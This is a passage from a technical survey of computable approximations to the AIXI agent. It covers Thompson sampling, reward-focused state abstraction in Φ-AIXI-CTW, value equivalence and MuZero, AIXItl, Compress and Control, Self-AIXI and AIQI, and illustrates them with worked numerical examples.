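### Thompson sampling

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, study an agent that explores by drawing one environment from its posterior, following the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then drawing again. The effective horizon is the number of cycles after which all remaining rewards count for less than a fraction ε of the total. If each cycle counts 0.99 times as much as the one before and ε is 0.01, the effective horizon is 459 cycles. The agent reduces ε towards zero over time.

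In the last example, this agent draws the promising environment about once in 20 draws and then abandons its old policy, although the average over both environments favors keeping it. The agent has to act on each draw long enough to benefit from a plan whose reward comes late. If a plan took 20 cycles and the agent drew again in each one, the chance of drawing the promising environment every time would be about 10<sup>−26</sup>.

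Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the best achievable value and the agent's value tends to zero in every environment in the class. The class must be countable and contain the true environment, but the environments need not be Markov, ergodic or fully observable. The theorem allows occasional periods of poor performance, however late in the agent's life, provided their probability tends to zero. It gives no rate of convergence, and Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for such large classes.

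The guarantee compares the agent with the best it can still do from its current position. If the 95% environment is the true one, the agent eventually departs from its policy and receives no further reward. Its behaviour then counts as optimal, because no action could do better. The separate result on total lost reward, which Suwandi cites, therefore applies only to recoverable environments.

Neither result applies directly to an agent like MC-AIXI-CTW. CTW's model class is uncountable, and the theorems assume an exactly optimal policy for each environment drawn, which a limited search can't provide. Like BAMCP, Thompson sampling needs a predictor from which it can draw whole environments.

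How well Thompson sampling works can also depend on how the designer divides the agent's uncertainty. A single round of Tiger can be modeled with two candidate environments, one with the tiger on the left and one with it on the right. In either environment, the optimal policy opens the safe door without listening, so an agent that samples one of the two opens a door at random, with an expected reward of −45. If the model class instead contains one environment in which the tiger's position is a hidden state, the optimal policy listens first, and so does Thompson sampling. Both versions give the same percept probabilities, so an expectimax planner would behave identically with either.

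## Building the model class around the decision problem

The case for co-design is that a predictor unable to represent everything it observes should use its limited capacity for whatever affects the agent's decisions. Log loss doesn't identify those things, because it depends only on how predictable each part of a percept is.

### A model that stores the wrong bit

Suppose a machine has two lamps and three buttons. Lamp A switches between on and off every cycle. Lamp B is on or off at random each cycle, and its state indicates one of the first two buttons. That button gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other gives it with probability 0.1. The third button always gives a reward of 0.6.

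The agent's model has one bit of state, so it can store lamp A or lamp B, but not both. It must predict the reward and the next lamps from this bit and the action. The table gives the log loss in bits per cycle when the agent presses one of the first two buttons at random.

| | Model stores lamp A | Model stores lamp B |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on next lamp A | 0 | 1 |
| Log loss on next lamp B | 1 | 1 |
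| Log loss on reward | 1 | 0.47 |
| Total log loss | 2 | 2.47 |
| Button an exact planner presses | Third | The one matching lamp B |
| True expected reward | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The model with the lower log loss predicts a lamp that is irrelevant to every decision, and its planner loses 0.3 per cycle. More experience does not correct this, because once the agent presses only the third button, the reward is certain, and storing lamp A gives a log loss of 1 bit, compared with 2 bits for storing lamp B.

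A model with room for both bits would have a loss of 1.47 and lead to the better action, so the conflict comes entirely from limited capacity. MC-AIXI-CTW would avoid it here because it has a separate tree for each percept bit, so the tree for the reward can use lamp B whatever the tree for lamp A uses. The conflict arises in models that compress the whole history into one state.

### Choosing states by their rewards

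Andrew McCallum's U-Tree (1996) is an early method that chooses its states by what they imply for reward. It grows a decision tree whose leaves are the agent's states. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) explains that U-Tree splits a state on a feature of the history if the resulting Q-values differ significantly. A Q-value is the expected total future reward from taking an action in a state. U-Tree checks significance with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two samples by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. On the lamp machine, splitting on lamp B separates cycles in which a button gives a reward 90% of the time from cycles in which it gives one 10% of the time. Splitting on lamp A leaves both groups at 50%, so U-Tree would not split on it.

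Testing one feature at a time can miss features that are useful only in combination. If a button gives a reward only when two random lamps match, knowing the state of one lamp leaves the chance of a reward at 1/2. Neither split passes the test, although the two lamps together predict the reward perfectly. Useless features can also pass by luck. At a 5% significance level, a thousand of them would produce about 50 false positives per round of testing.

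Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, set out to automate the step from raw histories to a small Markov decision process, which he called an art that takes designers significant effort. His criterion scores a whole map φ from histories to states, so it can credit features that are useful only in combination:

$$\mathrm{Cost}(\phi)=CL(s_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})+CL(r_{1:n}\mid s_{1:n},a_{1:n})+CL(\phi)$$

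CL is a code length in bits. The first two terms are essentially the log losses of predicting the states and the rewards, and the third penalises complicated maps. No term includes the code length of the observations, so a detail that the map ignores adds nothing to the total.

Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) first tested the method empirically in *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice*. Their algorithm selects a single context tree by random search and learns Q-values for its states directly from experience. They report that it outperformed U-Tree and, with less time and memory, was competitive with MC-AIXI-CTW, which averages over all the trees.

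The criterion can still select the wrong map, because it counts the full code length of the states. On the lamp machine, a map that stores lamp B takes 1.47 bits per cycle, 1 for the lamp and 0.47 for the reward. A map that stores nothing takes only 1 bit, all of it for the reward, and leads to the third button. Yang-Zhao and colleagues give a similar example, in which a reward of 1 occurs only when the observation has just changed, and then only a tenth of the time. A map that records the change takes 0.517 bits per cycle, and a map that records nothing takes 0.08. Actions have no effect in their example, so the map that records nothing predicts rewards less well but doesn't lead to worse decisions.

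To fix this, they drop the first term and score only the code lengths of the rewards and the map. Lamp B then scores better, at 0.47 bits against 1. But the new criterion undervalues features that affect rewards only through later states. Suppose loading a machine reduces an agent's reward by 0.3, a loaded machine yields a reward of 1 in the next cycle, and loading works only when a third lamp is on, which is half the time. A state that records whether the machine is loaded already predicts every reward, so adding the lamp only makes the map longer. Yet a planner with a horizon of 2 gains an average of 0.35 per cycle if it sees the lamp, because it loads only when loading works, compared with 0.2 if it can't see the lamp.

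### Logical state abstractions

Yang-Zhao and colleagues built this criterion into a successor of MC-AIXI-CTW called Φ-AIXI-CTW. Veness and colleagues had suggested that contexts could consist of answers to yes-or-no questions about the history. Φ-AIXI-CTW expresses such questions, or predicates, in a formal logic, so they can refer to counts, averages and trends as well as individual bits. In one test, the agent can bet in every cycle, and a bet is favorable only if the cycle's number is a multiple of one of several hidden numbers. The observations never change, so a context of recent bits helps little, but the predicate "the number of cycles so far is a multiple of 7" may be all the agent needs.

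The main test is an epidemic that spreads over a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 links between them. In each cycle, every person tests positive, tests negative or has no result, so there are about 10<sup>540</sup> possible observations. At two bits per person, a context of 96 bits would cover the results of 48 people. The agent can do nothing, quarantine some share of the most central people for one cycle, or vaccinate a group of them. Its reward falls by 1 for each person it quarantines, by 0.5 for each person it vaccinates, and by 1 or 10 for each positive test, depending on the experiment. Ending the epidemic raises the reward by 2 per person.

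Yang-Zhao and colleagues generated 1,489 predicates about infection rates, past actions and recent rewards. Even with CTW's efficient averaging, using all 1,489 was impractical. They therefore selected predicates as follows:

1. Draw 500 random subsets of eight predicates, and treat the eight answers as the agent's state.
2. For each possible reward, mark the combinations of state and action after which its odds exceed a threshold. The threshold has to be above the reward's overall odds, which can be low, so rare rewards still count.
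3. Remove every predicate whose answer never changes these marks.
4. Keep the predicates that survived in a large enough share of the subsets containing them.

This left between 23 and 34 predicates. An average predicate would have appeared in fewer than three of the subsets, so the vote was probably noisy. Yang-Zhao and colleagues note that the selection kept a few arbitrary predicates about sequences of past actions.

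The planner receives a Markov decision process whose states are the answers to the selected predicates. A modified CTW predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action alone, and ρUCT searches this model. Unlike histories, these states recur, so the choice of abstraction also affects planning by letting the agent keep its value estimates for its whole life and use far fewer simulations per decision.

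When each positive test carried a penalty of 10 and vaccines were weak, the agent learned to quarantine almost constantly and ended the epidemic quickly. With strong vaccines, it almost always vaccinated, and quarantined only at certain moments. It intervened less when the penalty was 1. U-Tree and a similar method did not improve with experience.

The most informative comparison kept the same predictor and planner and changed only the features. A standard random forest chose 30 of the 1,489 predicates, and the agent's performance with them got worse over time. Yang-Zhao and colleagues think the likely reason is that the forest chose predicates about trends in reward, while their own method chose predicates about changes in the infection rate. The experiment shows how much the choice of features matters, but both methods select features for predicting reward, so it doesn't compare such features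 with ones chosen for predicting whole observations.

The agent never learned that vaccinating a person more than twice brings no further benefit, because the predicates did not contain enough information to isolate that fact. Running such an agent for longer cannot make up for information missing from its states.

### Adding models during the agent's life

Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023) address this problem in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* by letting a human operator supply new predicates while the agent runs. Each new set of predicates defines another model with its own states, and the agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, averages over its current models.

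After each cycle, the agent multiplies a model's weight by the probability the model gave to the reward received. Observations don't affect the weights. A model added later has no record of predictions, so it gets the weight it would have if it had predicted as well as the whole mixture up to then. If a third model joins two that have run from the start, it begins with one third of the total weight. In HedgeAIXI, a simpler version, a new model takes the weight of the model it replaces, and that weight may be tiny.

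DynamicHedgeAIXI also averages after planning, whereas AIXI averages the predictions and then plans once. Each model runs its own tree search and returns a Q-value for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest weighted average. This lets the agent combine models with different states, but it loses part of the value of exploring. In the earlier example, L gives a reward of 1 in environment A, R gives 1 in environment B, and S gives 0.6 in both. Over two cycles, L has a Q-value of 2 under model A and 1 under model B, for an average of 1.5. S has a Q-value of 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 under both, because each model's search assumes the agent will know in the second cycle which environment it is in. Expectimax on the mixture chooses L, but averaging the Q-values favors S by 0.1 at any horizon. Without forced exploration, the agent would never find out which model is right.

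Yang-Zhao and colleagues bound the error in the mixture's values when the true environment switches among the supplied models. The sum of expected squared errors is at most

$$4kH^3r_{\max}^2\log|\bar M_T|$$

where k is the number of switches, H the horizon, and |M̄<sub>T</sub>| the number of models the agent has ever had. With 5 switches, 20 models, a horizon of 5 and rewards up to 1, that is about 7,500, so the typical error over 100,000 cycles is at most 0.27. The expectation is over histories that the supplied models would themselves generate. The bound therefore covers uncertainty about which model is currently right, but not the case in which all of them are wrong.

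The experiments simulated the human expert by replacing the lowest-weight model with a new one every 4,000 cycles. The share of informative predicates in the new models started at 5% and rose in steps of 5 percentage points. In epidemic control, the agent's performance was flat until useful models arrived, then rose well above U-Tree's, and it improved sooner than HedgeAIXI's. In one run, newly added models twice gained the highest weight between cycles 40,000 and 60,000. U-Tree learned a biased form of rock-paper-scissors more steadily than the agent did, since two predicates are enough for that game. Yang-Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their approach transfers "a huge burden of learning" to the human expert.

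### Value equivalence

Predicting immediate rewards is only part of what a planner needs, since its values also depend on which states follow. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, derive the requirement on the model from the planner's own calculations. Many planners repeatedly apply the Bellman update, which takes a function v that assigns a value to each state and looks one step further ahead under a policy π:

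$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim p}\bigl[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\,\bigr]$$

Here p gives the probabilities of the next state s′, and γ is the discount factor. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

For example, suppose an action leads to state x or state y with equal probability, and v assigns 1 to x, 0 to y and 0.5 to a third state z. A model that says the action always leads to z gives the same update as the true model, 0.5. Its log loss is infinite because it gives the true outcomes zero probability, but a planner that uses only v does as well with it as with the true model. If the planner also uses a function that assigns 1 to x and 0 to y and z, the two models are no longer equivalent, because the false model gives 0 for that function and the true model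 gives 0.5.

Each additional function or policy can rule out more models. With 10 states and 2 actions, the transition probabilities have 180 free parameters. Grimm and colleagues' bound implies that matching 5 linearly independent functions under 2 independent policies leaves at most 100 free, and that matching 10 such functions leaves only the true model, so value equivalence becomes the same requirement as accurate prediction.

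They also prove that fitting a model by maximum likelihood, which minimises log loss, can miss a value-equivalent model even when the model class contains one. In the lamp machine, for example, the model that stores lamp B is value equivalent to the truth for all functions that ignore lamp A, but minimising log loss selects the other model.

Grimm and colleagues trained models of restricted capacity on a grid of four rooms, a ball-catching game and a pole on a cart, either by maximum likelihood or to match value updates. The models trained to match value updates generally led to better policies, especially when capacity was most limited. But the designer had to choose which functions the models should match. The natural choice is the functions that the planner will produce, which depend on the planning algorithm and the model it uses.

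### MuZero

MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, resolves this circularity by training the model, the value function and the policy together. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given a simulator of their rules, and set records on Atari games.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes MuZero's three networks and the tree search that uses them. One network encodes the current situation as a list of numbers, a second calculates how an action changes that list and what reward follows, and a third estimates the situation's value and a probability for each action. The search uses an exploration bonus proportional to the learned action probabilities, and it uses value estimates in place of random rollouts. The networks are trained to match the rewards received, the share of search visits each action got, and a value target based partly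 on the search's estimates, so the planner's output is part of the predictor's training data. The loss does not require the networks to predict observations.

As He and colleagues note, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) connects this loss to the theory by showing that a simplified form of it is an upper bound on the model's error in estimating the values of a set of policies. Grimm and colleagues had suggested that MuZero's targets might cover roughly the policies and functions needed for planning in complex environments.

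He and colleagues tested how far that coverage extends. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, all of which had deterministic rules. The models predicted rewards well over a few steps when the agent followed its own policy, but the errors were larger for longer forecasts and for action sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training badly misjudged the better policies the same agent learned later, which limits how much a search could have improved on the policy at the time.

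To isolate the model's contribution, the researchers then ran the search with equal probabilities for all actions instead of the learned ones, and with rollouts instead of the learned values. With the learned model, this search worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. He et al. conclude that the learned action probabilities keep the search in regions where the model is accurate. MuZero's model therefore depends on the planner that helped train it, and can be useless with a standard tree search.

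It is less clear that training on values is the cause. Coverage is a problem for any learned model, and He and colleagues did not train comparable models to predict observations. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) reports a similar decline in a model that does predict observations. The researchers froze the model while the agent's policy kept changing. Late in training, agreement on the widest-margin comparisons between actions was 53–64%, compared with 88–93% for a model that kept learning.

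*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) shows that losses like MuZero's favor models with little randomness, even if these give the wrong values. This matters for approximations of AIXI because their environments are usually stochastic. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the loss is the squared difference between the value of one sampled prediction and the value of the actual outcome. The true model has an expected loss of 0.5. A model that always predicts a state worth 0.4 has an expected loss of only 0.26, although the correct average value is 0.5. The paper proposes a corrected loss without this bias.

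### New rewards, guarantees and generality

A predictor trained on whole percepts can serve a new goal. If the designer starts rewarding something the agent already observes, expectimax can use the old percept probabilities with the new rewards. A model that stores information only about lamp B would not help if the reward came to depend on lamp A.

Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, measured this kind of omission in a network similar to those in recent model-based agents. Four hidden variables determined everything relevant to a family of tasks. When the training target was a single value, a linear readout of the network's state recovered about 10% of the variance in the four variables, compared with 77% when the target covered all four. Training on one, two, three or four independent targets led the network to represent exactly that many variables. A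 single reward was enough when the variables were visible in every image and the network also learned to reconstruct the images. Vakalis did not measure how well an agent could act using what the network represented.

These results suggest training on many rewards at once. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) works out how many are needed for Q-values to determine the true transition probabilities. A single goal in a maze may not be enough, because two squares at the same distance from it have the same value. In a finite environment with deterministic rules, one reward function is enough if it gives every state a different value. With random transitions, the guarantee requires at least as many reward functions as states.

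In practice fewer goals can be enough. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move a simulated arm to four goal positions, then extracted a model of the arm from the agents' Q-values. Policies trained entirely in that model were close to optimal at reaching target velocities, which the agents had never been trained to do. These agents learned values without a planner, so the result doesn't show that MuZero's model would transfer as well. *VPFlow* (2026) applies the same idea to model learning, with a value function that takes the goal as an input. But as the set of goals grows, the model has to represent more of the environment and saves less capacity.

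Co-design also weakens the guarantees based on log loss. Yang-Zhao and colleagues prove a version of Hutter's bound for the rewards in Φ-AIXI-CTW, but it covers only learning with a given set of predicates. The selection step can discard a predicate that the rewards depend on, with no bound on how often this happens, and the error can then keep growing forever. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), an algorithm that fits its model to value targets has a bound on total lost reward that matches those of established methods under standard assumptions. Such a bound limits lost reward directly, which log loss alone cannot do for an agent that acts, but it holds only for the rewards used in training.

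The loss of generality is harder to measure. Solomonoff's prior gives some weight to every computable regularity, whereas Φ-AIXI-CTW can find only regularities that someone's list of predicates can express. But MC-AIXI-CTW already lost most of that generality by restricting its models to recent bits. For the epidemic, 1,489 well-chosen predicates probably cover more of what matters than 96 bits of raw test results.

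### Co-design or prior knowledge

One could object that much of this is ordinary prior knowledge. Every approximation of AIXI needs a model class, and an expert who says that infection rates matter in an epidemic is describing the environment, which would help an agent with any planner. To distinguish prior knowledge from tailoring to the decision problem, we can hold the environment and the recorded history fixed and consider what would change the model.

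| Method | Would new rewards change the model? | Would a new planner change it? |
|---|---|---|
| CTW | Only its predictions of reward | No |
| Feature reinforcement learning | Yes | No |
| Φ-AIXI-CTW | Yes | No |
| DynamicHedgeAIXI | Yes, through the weights | No |
| U-Tree | Yes | Yes, through the Q-values |
| MuZero | Yes | Yes, through the search targets |

By this test, only U-Tree and MuZero fit the model to the planner. The three methods that fall between those two and CTW fit it to the task. Their designers replaced log loss on percepts with a measure that gives reward special importance, but they can still rank predictors without knowing which planner will use them. The new measure conflicts with the accuracy premise as stated, though a defender of separability could accept it and still choose the model and the planner separately.

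The loading machine shows why that defence fails when capacity is limited. Suppose the model has room for one more feature, either the lamp that shows when loading works or another that would raise the immediate reward by 0.1 per cycle. A planner with a horizon of 1 never loads, because it counts the immediate loss of 0.3 but not the later reward. The lamp is therefore worth nothing to it, and the other feature is better. With a horizon of 2, the lamp is worth 0.15 per cycle, which makes it the better choice. No ranking of the two models that ignores the horizon can therefore be right for both planners.

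## Universal agents that do without a planner

Expectimax has to search because the value of an action depends on later actions that the agent has not yet chosen. If we fix a policy for those later actions, the value becomes an ordinary expected value, which a program can learn to predict. An agent could therefore predict the total reward that follows each action under its present behaviour, take the action with the highest prediction, and update the predictions as its behaviour changes. Three of the agents below recast planning as prediction in this way, while Hutter's AIXItl removes the division between predictor and planner differently.

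### AIXItl

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* considers and rejects the obvious way to limit AIXI's computing time, which keeps induction and planning separate. The agent restricts the mixture to environments that a program of at most l bits can compute in at most t steps, and runs expectimax on the result. This takes about 2<sup>l</sup> times as long as expectimax in a single environment of that kind, and we can expect the agent to outperform only agents that also plan by brute force. That is a weak standard, because a chess program that plans by brute force in a reasonable time plays very badly.

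AIXItl instead compares whole programs for acting, whatever methods they use. In each cycle, a candidate program p reads the history h and outputs an action and a number w<sub>p</sub>(h), its estimate of the reward it will go on to earn. The estimate must never be too high:

$$w_p(h)\le V^{p}_{\xi}(h)\quad\text{for every history } h$$

Here V<sup>p</sup><sub>ξ</sub>(h) is the expected future reward of following p under AIXI's mixture ξ. No program can calculate this value exactly, so AIXItl accepts only candidates for which it has found a proof of the inequality. It works as follows:

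1. List all strings of a chosen length l<sub>P</sub>, and keep those that prove the inequality for some program.
2. Discard every program longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history for up to t steps each. If a program has not finished by then, set its estimate to 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest estimate, receive a percept, and return to step 3.

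The search for proofs takes on the order of l<sub>P</sub><sup>2</sup>·2<sup>l<sub>P</sub></sup> steps, but happens only once. Each cycle then takes on the order of t·2<sup>l</sup> steps. If l is 100 bits, or about twelve characters of text, and t is a million, a machine that performs 10<sup>18</sup> steps per second would need about 40 billion years per cycle.

Under the optimality theorem, AIXItl's value estimate in every history is at least as high as that of any program that satisfies the limits on length, running time and proof length. The theorem therefore compares estimates, not rewards. Suppose one program has a value of 5 but an estimate of 3, and another has a value and an estimate of 4. AIXItl follows the second program, even though its value is 1 lower.

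A program that acts well but has no short proof is excluded. MC-AIXI-CTW in its present form would fail the test, because an average over sampled futures sometimes exceeds the true value, and a value calculated with suffix trees need not be a lower bound on the value under ξ. As the limits grow, however, the best provable estimate in any given history approaches AIXI's own value. One can approximate that value from below, so a program that improves its lower bound for a fixed number of steps and then stops never overestimates its own value.

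AIXItl has no predictor or planner for a designer to choose. The mixture ξ appears only in the inequality that the proofs must establish. The selected program might contain a model and a tree search, or it might be a list of responses. Hutter speculates that analysing such programs might reveal familiar AI methods.

### Compress and Control

In a Markov decision process with a fixed policy π, the return is the total reward over the next m cycles. Veness, Bellemare and colleagues (2014), in *Compress and Control*, estimate the probability of each return directly, without simulating the cycles in between. They use Bayes' rule to obtain the value of action a in state s:

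$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{z} z\;\frac{P(s\mid z,a)\,P(z\mid a)}{\sum_{z'}P(s\mid z',a)\,P(z'\mid a)}$$

P stands for long-run frequencies under π, and z runs over the possible returns. The model predicts the state from the return that followed it. In practice, the algorithm groups past states by action and return, and trains a separate density model on each group.

Suppose a return of 1 followed 30% of the uses of an action, and a return of 0 followed the other 70%. Sort the states in which the action was used into two buckets, one for each return. If the present state makes up 10% of the return-1 bucket and 2% of the return-0 bucket, the probability of a return of 1 is (0.3 × 0.1)/(0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.02), or about 0.68. Any data compressor can supply the density model, which gives the probability of a state within each bucket. If adding a state to a bucket lengthens the compressed data by b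 bits, the state has probability 2<sup>−b</sup> in that bucket, so a state that takes three fewer bits in one bucket than in the other is eight times as likely there.

Veness and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to Q<sup>π</sup> if the density models converge to the true frequencies. The proof assumes a finite process that, under π, can always get from any state to any other and does not cycle with a fixed period. The value errors shrink as 1/√n if the density models' errors do, and a version of CTW achieves this rate for the state model. The theorem does not cover control, because an agent that acts on its estimates keeps changing π.

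They first tested the method on a fixed policy for a simplified form of blackjack with 200 states. Its estimates closely tracked those of ordinary averaging over observed returns, and were slightly better early on. They then had agents use the method's estimates to choose actions in the video game Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, with a horizon of 80 steps (about five seconds). After 2 million steps, agents that used the Lempel–Ziv compressor averaged −0.09 per game, and agents that counted image patches averaged 3.29. The standard errors were about 2, so these results don't show which of the two models is better. Agents that used a third model, based on logistic regression, averaged −17.87.

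With SkipCTS, a more sophisticated relative of CTW, the method learned a near-optimal policy in Pong and competitive ones in Freeway and Q\*bert. Veness and colleagues also used SkipCTS as a forward model for Monte Carlo tree search. The best of these agents never scored above −14 in Pong and did no better than random in the other two games, although it used orders of magnitude more computation. They consider it premature to draw general conclusions, but the comparison is direct evidence against separability in design, because the same kind of density model was nearly useless for simulating the future but very useful for recognising states that precede high returns.

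The method also has to distinguish between returns, which limits the rewards it can handle. With rewards of 0 or 1 and a horizon of 80, there are only 81 possible returns. If each reward counts slightly less than the one before, there can be as many as 2<sup>80</sup>, and the agent would have to group them.

### Self-AIXI

Compress and Control assumes that the agent sees the full state. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, works with whole histories, as AIXI does. It keeps AIXI's mixture of environments ξ and adds ζ, a mixture of policies that predicts the agent's own actions. With a discount factor γ, and rewards scaled so that values lie between 0 and 1, its equation is

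$$Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)=\sum_x \xi(x\mid ha)\Bigl[(1-\gamma)\,r(x)+\gamma\sum_{a'}\zeta(a'\mid hax)\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(hax,a')\Bigr],\qquad a_t\in\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

Self-AIXI takes a maximum only when it chooses the present action. For the next action a′, it averages over the actions it expects to take, whereas expectimax would take a maximum there too.

The example with actions L, R and S shows how this can still lead to a good plan. Suppose the agent repeatedly plays the two-cycle game, with a coin toss selecting environment A or B for each round, and already knows these rules. If ζ predicts that the second action will be random, the agent starts with S, for the same reason that random rollouts favored S. But the second choice in a round needs no planning. If a first L wins, the agent takes L again, and if it loses, the agent takes R. As ζ's predictions come to reflect these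 choices, the value of a first L rises. If ζ gives the correct second action a probability of q and divides the rest equally between the other two, a first L is worth 0.8 + 0.7q. This is more than the 1.2 from playing S twice once q exceeds 0.57, and it approaches 1.5 as q approaches 1.

The agent can observe these second choices only in rounds that start with L, but at first it always starts with S. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) says that Self-AIXI reaches AIXI's optimal value under suitable assumptions but still needs enough exploration.

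The convergence proof also requires ζ to give positive weight to the policy the agent follows, even though that policy depends on ζ. This condition is called a *grain of truth*. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that Catt and colleagues assumed the condition without constructing a class of policies that satisfies it.

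A *reflective oracle* is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle itself. If a program asks what it will do and then does the opposite, any definite answer is wrong, but the oracle can consistently give each of two actions a probability of 1/2. If policies and environments share one such oracle, the class of policies that use it contains a version of Self-AIXI built from a mixture over those policies and a mixture over the environments. This theorem shows that the agent can have consistent beliefs about itself, but it doesn't show that the agent acts well.

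*A Model-Free Universal AI* proves the missing guarantee for a version of Self-AIXI that takes a random action with fixed probability τ. If both classes contain the truth, the agent's value eventually stays within ε of the best achievable value, where ε depends on τ.

Replacing the later maxima with averages saves a lot of computation. About 740 simulated futures are enough to estimate an average between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, whatever the horizon. Self-AIXI is in effect the one-step rollout planner from the MC-AIXI-CTW experiments, except that its rollouts use predictions of the agent's own actions instead of random ones.

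### AIQI

*A Model-Free Universal AI* goes further by dropping the environment model too. Its agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), predicts the discounted return over the next H cycles, rounded down to a multiple of 1/M:

$$z_t=\frac{1}{M}\Bigl\lfloor M(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\Bigr\rfloor,\qquad \hat Q(h,a)=\sum_z z\,\psi(z\mid ha)$$

The predictor ψ is a Bayesian mixture whose candidates predict returns instead of percepts. With probability 1 − τ, AIQI takes the action with the highest Q̂, and otherwise it picks an action at random.

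Returns arrive late, which complicates the induction. If H is 4, the return from cycle 97 includes the reward of cycle 100, so it isn't available when the agent chooses its action in cycle 100. AIQI therefore divides the cycles among N predictors, where N is at least H, and each predictor records a return only every N cycles. With N = 4, the predictor for cycle 100 uses the returns from cycles 96, 92, 88 and so on, all of which are complete.

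The main theorem assumes that ψ has a grain of truth, meaning that its candidates include the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy. For any ε, one can then choose τ, M, H and N so that, with probability 1, the agent's value eventually stays within ε of the best achievable in every environment of the class. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the conditions require τ to be at most 0.001, M at least 1,000, H at least 66 and N at least 104. The environments need not be Markov or ergodic. AIQI is also asymptotically ε-optimal under the mixture ξ, for which AIXI is optimal by definition.

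The paper compares AIQI-CTW, a computable version that predicts returns with context trees, with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. Each agent ran with eight random seeds. AIQI-CTW had the advantage on all three problems in plots of average reward against computing time. In the grid, AIQI-CTW calculates the probabilities of 13 possible returns for each of four actions, 52 in total, while MC-AIXI-CTW samples 480 percepts in 40 simulations of 12 cycles.

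This comparison used a small computing budget. MC-AIXI-CTW ran for only 10,000 cycles, and in the grid it used 40 simulations per decision, compared with the 500 that gave near-optimal results in the original experiments. The paper acknowledges that MC-AIXI-CTW can perform optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. The choice of problems also favors an agent without a planner, because one-step rollouts did about as well as tree search on all three in the original experiments. Extended Tiger, where one-step rollouts failed, would be a harder test.

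### Returns from another policy

A predicted return holds only for the policy that produced the data. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proves that this can mislead AIQI permanently if another policy generates its history. In a small version of the example, each episode has three actions. Playing action 1 all three times gives a reward of 1, starting with action 1 but later switching gives 0, and starting with any other action gives 0.2. After starting with action 1, the policy that generated the data repeats it twice only 10% of the time. AIQI correctly learns that episodes starting with action 1 have an average return of 0.1, so it starts with another action and receives 0.2.

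A planner with an environment model would learn from the same records that three 1s give a reward of 1. Hutter proved that AIXI eventually acts optimally on another policy's data if some agent could do so in every environment in the class. The AIQI theorem shows that AIQI lacks this property, even if we allow a small loss. Self-AIXI has an accurate environment model in this example, but Self-AIXI also values a first 1 at 0.1 if ζ has learned the other policy's behavior.

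An agent that generates its own data keeps improving the policy whose returns it observes. Suppose there are two actions and τ is 0.1, so the agent takes its preferred action 95% of the time. When random actions have produced two 1s, it learns that a third 1 gives a reward of 1 and starts to prefer it. The return after two 1s rises to 0.95. The agent then learns to prefer a second 1, and the return after a first 1 rises to 0.95<sup>2</sup>, or 0.90. Starting with action 1 now looks better than the alternative, which gives 0.2. The improvement has moved backwards from the last action to the first, as in an expectimax calculation, but over many episodes.

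The proof for AIQI turns this into an inequality. Let G(h) be the amount by which the policy's value falls short of the best achievable after history h, and let g(h) be the most it could gain by changing only its next action. Then

$$G(h)\le g(h)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\bigl[G(h')\bigr]$$

where h′ is the history one cycle later, after the action for which the optimal value exceeds the policy's own value by the most. If no single change could gain more than 0.005 in any history, and γ is 0.9, the total shortfall is at most 0.005/(1 − 0.9) = 0.05. The agent can therefore reach a near-optimal plan by one-step improvements alone, provided it makes them in all the histories that matter.

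The agent has to reach those histories by random exploration, which is very slow. For the parameters above and two actions, the proof covers hypothetical plans of up to 38 cycles, and any particular sequence of 38 actions may have a probability as low as 10<sup>−125</sup>. The proof therefore applies only once the prediction error along the agent's actual path is below about 10<sup>−129</sup>. Actual learning may be much faster, since a predictor can generalise between histories, but the theorem gives no rate.

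Learning by experience also requires an environment where the agent can recover from mistakes. If one of two actions leads irrevocably to Hutter's hell, AIQI with τ = 0.001 has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of taking it at random in each cycle, even after learning to avoid it. The optimality theorem still holds because, like the one for Thompson sampling, it compares the agent's performance only with the best still achievable. An exact planner whose model predicts the trap would never take that action.

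### Agents that predict themselves as part of the world

Self-AIXI uses one mixture to predict its environment and another to predict its own actions. As Wyeth and colleagues define it, an action is evidence only about the agent's own later actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* merges the two into a single mixture over *universes*, programs that generate both the agent's actions and its percepts, so an action can also change the agent's beliefs about the world.

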